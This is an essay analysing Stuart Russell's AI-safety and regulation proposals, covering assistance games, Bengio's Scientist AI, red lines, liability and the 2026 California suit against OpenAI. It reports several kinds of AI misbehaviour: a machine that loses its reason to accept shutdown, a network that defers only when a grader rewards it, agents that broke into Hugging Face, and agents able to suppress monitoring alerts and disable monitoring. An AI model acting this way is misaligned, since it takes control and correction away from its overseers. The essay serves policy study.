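Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has little reason left to obey them. This would be harmless if the machine had learned correctly, but if it is confident and wrong, it has no incentive to leave the off switch alone just when people most need it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) raises a related objection. It constructs examples in which a programmer's mistake in describing the possible human goals removes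 the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

The objection is weaker when the possible loss is much larger than the gain. Suppose the machine is 99% confident that an action is good, and the action is worth +10 if good but −1,000 if bad. Acting at once is worth −0.1 on average, and waiting for a person to decide is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, where e is the probability that the person judges wrongly. Waiting is therefore the best choice unless the person is wrong about half the time or more. A machine that accounted for how bad extinction is would have a strong reason to check with people even when it was nearly certain. But it would have to judge that correctly, which is part of what people are trying to ensure.

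Russell acknowledges other gaps. In a 2025 lecture, according to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he asked, among other things, whether a machine should serve its designer, its user or everybody, and how much weight it should give to future generations. People's wishes also change, and a machine could manipulate people into wanting something easier to provide.

Engineers would also have to get a machine to play the game. If they trained a neural network to do it, the network might learn to defer only when it predicted that a grader would reward deference, much as the late snapshot of o3 kept its promises. Russell would prefer to build AI from components that engineers understand, so that they could analyse the whole system as they do a nuclear plant. That would avoid the problem, but nobody has built such a system that can compete with the best neural networks.

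Researchers have begun to scale up assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build structures in Minecraft without being told what the structures are. The assistant reduced the number of actions that human players needed, even though there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is a large advance on examples with an off switch and three choices, but a block-building game is much simpler than office work or medicine. Russell said in 2024 that his field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and use one of its systems instead.

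### Yoshua Bengio's predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke at AI Safety Connect Day, wants to avoid building a machine that acts on its own. His non-profit, LawZero, is working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals or stake in the future. It would answer questions and leave the decisions to someone else, whereas Russell's machine would pursue people's interests while remaining unsure what they are.

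Misleading evidence can make a false statement look almost certain, so The Manila Times goes too far in saying that the design would mathematically prevent the AI from asserting falsehoods with high confidence. A more realistic aim is for the AI to express no more confidence than its evidence supports.

Russell has suggested something similar for mathematics. His "formal oracles" would only choose the next valid step in a proof, so they could tell people what follows from a set of assumptions but could not lie or manipulate anyone. He thinks engineers could prove such systems safe fairly easily and still get great economic value from them.

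A predictor is safer than an agent only as long as people use it just to make predictions. Someone could repeatedly ask it which plan would make the most money and have another program carry out the answer. Together the two programs would form an agent, and the predictor's lack of goals would offer little protection. Companies have a commercial reason to connect the two, since customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that gives advice. Bengio admitted in New Delhi that the major companies are not prioritizing his approach.

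He has also proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. Russell's acceptable level of risk could serve as the limit if the estimates were accurate at such low probabilities. The guardrail would also be another safeguard added to a system after it was built.

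## What governments would have to require

Russell wants governments to license AI much as they license power stations and aircraft. His articles and talks of 2025 and 2026 suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. The government sets a limit on the probability of each kind of harm.
2. Before releasing a system, the developer presents evidence that it meets every limit.
3. An independent body checks the evidence.
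4. The government refuses permission if the evidence is too weak, and withdraws permission if the system later turns out to be more dangerous than the developer claimed.

Russell has said most about the first two steps. The other two follow from his comparisons with building inspections and aircraft certification.

The limits would differ greatly between harms. In the January 2026 webinar, Russell contrasted a tolerance of one impersonation a month with an extinction limit of 1 in 100 million per year, which is about a billion times stricter. In an interview published the same day in Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, he said the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be "zero". A limit of zero can't work as a rule, because no evidence could show that a system's risk is exactly zero. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, a regulator could at least compare an estimate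 of the risk with the limit.

The government would also have to decide which dangers each limit covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from rocket launches. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If an AI regulator allowed a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction from engineered viruses and the same again from loss of control, each limit would match Russell's, but the total risk allowed would be twice his.

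Approval before release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Russell's more recent proposal, in a June 2026 column for The Guardian, would require licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build frontier systems as well as before they release them, according to a summary by the news site AInauten. Nuclear regulators in the United States traditionally worked this way, issuing one permit to build a reactor and a second licence to run it. An AI regulator deciding on the first permit would have no system to examine, so it would have to judge the training plan, the security of the test environment and the company's record.

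### Behavioural red lines

A general-purpose AI system is harder to certify than an aircraft because nobody can list everything it should avoid. Russell told Handelsblatt that an aeroplane shouldn't touch the ground unless someone wants it to, whereas AI can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposes starting with behavioural red lines. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) quotes his advice to a forum in Hong Kong to "write down some things that you definitely don't want the systems to do".

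Russell and eight co-authors list nine possible red lines for AI in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The list includes bans on an AI copying itself without permission, breaking into computer systems, helping people make weapons of mass destruction and pretending to be human. Russell and his co-authors argue that a good red line is clear, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere. Some of the nine don't meet all three criteria. The ban on helping with weapons is not fully clear, because whether a chatbot's advice is useful depends partly on what the user already knows. A ban on defamation would vary by country, because countries define it differently.

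*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that regulators handle vague cases by marking one boundary where behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable, then studying examples to narrow the gap. That might be fairly easy for self-replication. It would be much harder for power-seeking, since an AI system that asks for more computing time may only be trying to finish its task.

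The World Economic Forum article also says that a red line should be difficult to comply with, requiring much more than an output filter. This difficulty explains why Russell cares about relatively small harms. To prove that its system will never copy itself, a company would have to understand that system far better than any company understands its models today. The red line would force the company to do the engineering that a limit on extinction risk also requires.

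However, a system could respect all nine red lines and still cause a catastrophe that none of them covers. Regulators would still need probabilities, because they can't test for compliance with a prohibition without setting a maximum failure rate. Russell, for example, would tolerate an occasional impersonation.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for an international agreement. Russell's version goes further than a list of banned behaviours, because it would require developers to prove in advance that their systems comply. The OECD article accepts that developers of large language models probably can't do this yet, but argues that the necessary level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself, regardless of what developers can currently prove.

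### Liability and hardware

Russell also wants to make companies pay for the harm they cause. According to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, he complained that software companies have long used their licence terms to avoid responsibility, and cited a Microsoft licence that capped the company's liability at $5. He would prefer something like strict liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

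The threat of lawsuits would make companies buy insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures before selling it. Russell cites the precedent of domestic electricity, which caused many fires and electrocutions in its early years. American insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products and still certifies them. He reports that economists at Berkeley think liability is probably the most powerful tool available.

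Legal liability strongly deters companies from risking fraud, defamation or a hacked hospital, but it hardly deters them from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The most a company could lose is also far too small compared with the harm. If each life is worth the $10 million that American policymakers use, 8.2 billion lives are worth $82 quadrillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only about 1/82,000 of that, so its shareholders have no financial reason to treat extinction as worse than bankruptcy. Insurers have the same problem, since they could not pay such a claim and would not expect to receive one.

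Russell's most technically ambitious proposal is to build chips that check a proof of a program's safety before running it, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. He focuses on chips because making advanced ones takes very expensive equipment and tens of thousands of engineers, whereas anyone can copy dangerous software for almost nothing and publish it anonymously. The proof could come with the program, so no central authority would have to approve each use. Russell says the hardware and security specialists he has consulted are reasonably optimistic.

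For today's largest models, though, the chip would have nothing to check. Chips could instead check for a regulator's digital signature on an approved model. That would be possible sooner, but it would bring back the central authority that Russell hopes to avoid. Chips already in data centres would also need some other control.

### Why the companies don't stop by themselves

Russell looks to governments because he thinks companies are stuck in a race. In NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026), he says that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire them. He claims that some have said this publicly and others have told him in private.

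Competition is a better explanation than investor pressure for why AI companies don't stop. Elon Musk controls his own AI company and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders can't easily remove either. But even a chief executive with complete control has little reason to stop alone. If a rival carries on, the company that stops loses its customers and influence, while the world remains in nearly as much danger. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each might still race as long as the others do. A rule that binds them all would remove that reason to race.

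The events of September 2026 fit this account fairly well. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Amodei proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* adds that all three wanted oversight backed by governments.

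Independent evaluation and common standards are close to the second and third steps of Russell's procedure. Calling for them doesn't amount to accepting his limit, however, and a company loses much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down first.

Governments were reluctant to impose such requirements. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating concerns about AI. *Making AI safer is not impossible* (Hindustan Times, 2026) argues that a safer path is technically feasible, but that American companies are at odds with their government, and America with China. The New World reported that Russell had compared governments to "deer in the headlights" in Munich that January.

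Russell told NDTV that one chief executive considered a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark.

### What existing rules require

No major government has set a maximum acceptable probability for extinction or any other catastrophe caused by AI. The main rules differ in what evidence they require and who reviews it.

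| Rules | Status | Harm covered | Evidence required | Who checks | Numerical limit on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Tests, a risk assessment and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | None |
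| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | The attorney general, after a suspected violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | A new state office and the attorney general | None |
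| India's guidelines | Published in November 2025; no general AI law | Mostly harms that older laws cover, such as fraud | Mostly voluntary | Existing regulators | None |
| China's rules for generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Mainly prohibited content | A security assessment with sample tests | The internet regulator, before launch | None |

The European Union's rules on catastrophic risk come closest to what Russell wants. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they define levels of risk in advance and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But each company proposes its own acceptable level of risk,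 usually in terms of what the model can do, and can release the model without waiting for approval.

Russell told Handelsblatt that when Europeans wrote the Act, people had no clear idea of what makes regulation effective. His test is whether complying with the rules necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level. The Act fails this test for extinction risk, because a developer could complete every assessment and still release a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone if the developer had argued persuasively that the risk was lower.

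California's law relies on disclosure more than approval. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and follow what they publish. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's threshold of 50 casualties happens to resemble the British criterion for major industrial accidents, but California's law doesn't attach a frequency to it.

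New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, although New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's usual 15 days. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

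India decided against a general AI law and relies on existing statutes, voluntary commitments and advice from its AI Safety Institute. It has been more willing to act on specific harms, and in February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated images and videos. The labelling rule is a reasonable way to deal with deepfakes, but it sets no limit on extinction risk like the one Russell proposed in New Delhi the same month.

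China requires developers to get approval before releasing a public chatbot, but the rules address a different harm. Developers must show that their models won't produce prohibited content, much of it political. Under the technical standard, at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. An error rate of up to 1 in 10 is not strict, and testers can measure it in an afternoon. Still, Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models under these rules, which is some evidence that requiring approval before release needn't stop an AI industry.

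### The companies' own limits

The leading companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's, for instance, distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities. The company's own staff usually run the tests, though outsiders sometimes test the models too, and its executives decide what to do about the results.

A few frameworks contain numbers, but not probabilities of catastrophe. Under limits that Musk's xAI set itself in August 2025, its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on certain tests and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. These limits are easier to check than Russell's because they apply to test scores, but nobody knows how either score relates to the chance of extinction.

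Anthropic once made the firmest promise, committing in its 2023 policy to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this unilateral commitment with plans for safety work, regular risk reports and a more conditional willingness to delay. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

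These changes support Russell's view that voluntary limits are weakest when competition is strongest. They also help explain why Amodei called in September for everyone to slow down together, after deciding that his company shouldn't promise to stop alone.

### Risk thresholds that inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a less rigid use of numerical limits. They distinguish risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, from the capability thresholds that companies already use. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but capabilities are much easier to measure. The researchers therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

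Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government allows AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a successful biological attack, and analysts estimate that ten would-be attackers a year would use the model. Split across ten attackers, that limit lets the model raise each one's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If an attacker without AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the model reaches the capability threshold when it would double that chance. Testers can look for that point by comparing how volunteers perform on harmless versions of the task with and without the model. If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from getting help, the permitted increase for each attacker who still gets help is ten times larger.

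This procedure has advantages over a capability threshold that a company chooses by instinct. It lets a government treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and it leaves companies free to find the cheapest safeguards. It also sets the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows a model's results, when a company has less reason to favor a level that fits what it has built. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose that level.

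They nevertheless advise against basing any decision automatically on the thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and companies would be tempted to produce low ones. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of a possible attack, so that no single person can adjust the overall estimate. Regulators would also have to make difficult judgements about the value of lives, benefits and future generations. Existing practice offers little guidance, since the tolerated frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths varies by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

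For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, it is natural to count only the risk that a new model adds. Regulators would also have to set the baseline for that measurement, because companies racing each other could otherwise include their rivals' future models in it. Each company could then argue that its own model adds almost nothing, and all of them could be reckless together.

Koessler and colleagues would let a bad estimate trigger further tests or a warning to the regulator, who might then veto the model. Russell would make permission depend on good evidence. The difference matters most when nobody can produce a credible estimate. Koessler and colleagues' approach seems more practical for biological attacks, because analysts can study attackers, materials and the help a model provides. For loss of control, no test score corresponds to a risk of 1 in 100 million, so a capability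 threshold would only obscure the lack of a risk estimate. A government could reasonably use their method for biological attacks and Russell's burden of proof for loss of control.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in the first large test of liability against a frontier developer. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

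Bonta relied on broad laws that were not written for AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while public nuisance law protects a community's shared rights. The state wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money, give up related profits and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants.

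The penalties could be tiny. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted every misleading statement, or every person who received one, the total could be far larger. The measurable damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

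In California's case against OpenAI, a court order would matter more than the money. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices because they could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. Such an order would govern future conduct, which makes it more like regulation than compensation for an accident. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

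OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. The first point is a poor defence but a good argument for general rules, because a court can order one company to improve, four months after the harm, while its competitors continue as before. If the judge punished OpenAI for what it disclosed, other companies might disclose less, so a government that relies on liability needs to make reporting compulsory.

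### Innovation and the Chernobyl argument

Russell thinks most of the benefits of AI don't depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans at every kind of mental work. This is his answer to the most common objection to strict rules, that they would deprive people of useful technology. His best example is the protein-folding software whose creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It solved one scientific problem and posed no risk of taking over the world. The Verge Today quotes him as saying "I just think it's nonsense" in reply to people who say that medical diagnosis requires accepting dangerous AGI. He said companies could comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe.

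A pause on the most capable systems would sacrifice real benefits. General-purpose models help doctors, programmers and scientists, and nobody can tell in advance which discoveries a narrow system would miss. The loss would be smaller if Russell is right that the companies will probably fail anyway. He told Handelsblatt that he sees only a 25% chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving before the investment bubble bursts.

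He also argues that weak regulation can destroy an industry. In the webinar he said that Boeing had bypassed certification to rush its 737 Max 8 to market. Two crashes killed 346 people, cost about $80 billion and, in his view, let Airbus take the lead in commercial aviation. The American regulator did certify the aircraft, but it had let Boeing's employees do much of the work, and Boeing had not fully explained the software involved in the crashes. The case is still good evidence for Russell's third step, because a certificate is worth little if the applicant controls what the inspector sees.

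Russell's other example is nuclear power, where he says the Chernobyl disaster, not regulation, stopped the industry's growth. If so, AI companies should welcome rules that prevent a similar disaster in their own industry. The accident certainly hurt nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum the following year, and Italy closed its remaining reactors.

But the decline in reactor construction began before Chernobyl. Construction started on about 40 reactors worldwide in 1976 and on an average of fewer than 20 a year in the first half of the 1980s. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, eight years before the accident, and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered since 1975. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs were rising, partly because safety requirements kept changing.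 Regulation therefore caused some of the decline that Russell attributes to the accident.

A more modest version of his argument still holds. An accident can turn the public against a whole industry, including companies that did nothing wrong, and often leads to the hurried rules that make construction so expensive. AI companies would do better with demanding rules that they know before they start building.

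### Foreign rivals, incumbents and enforcement

Opponents of American regulation often say that it would let China win the AI race. Russell answers that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Chinese companies can do as they like, but a weaker one to a company facing a limit on extinction risk, because China's binding rules are strict mainly about content.

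Russell's own account of the danger gives him a better answer, which is that if nobody can control the system at the end of the race, the winner dies with everyone else. This will persuade only governments that believe the risk is substantial, and even they may carry on if they doubt that their rivals believe it too. His procedure would therefore need at least an agreement between the United States and China, with some way to check compliance. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

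Licensing could entrench established companies. A company with billions in revenue can pay hundreds of safety specialists and wait a long time for approval, while a new competitor may run out of money. When established companies ask for licensing, it is reasonable to suspect that they expect to pass. California limits this effect by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such an exemption makes little sense for extinction risk, because a dangerous system from a small company would be just as deadly. A fairer arrangement would exempt weak systems, whoever makes them, and use public money for independent tests.

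Enforcement may be the hardest part. The World Economic Forum article warns of differences between jurisdictions, regulators with too few resources and technology that changes faster than the rules. A regulator would also need engineers who can challenge a company's estimates, but AI companies can pay those engineers far more. Hardware checks could help the regulator find large training projects, but they would be less useful if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

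A regulator would also depend on companies for much of its information. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. If that is right, anyone relying on the company's public reports would have learned of at most a third of them.
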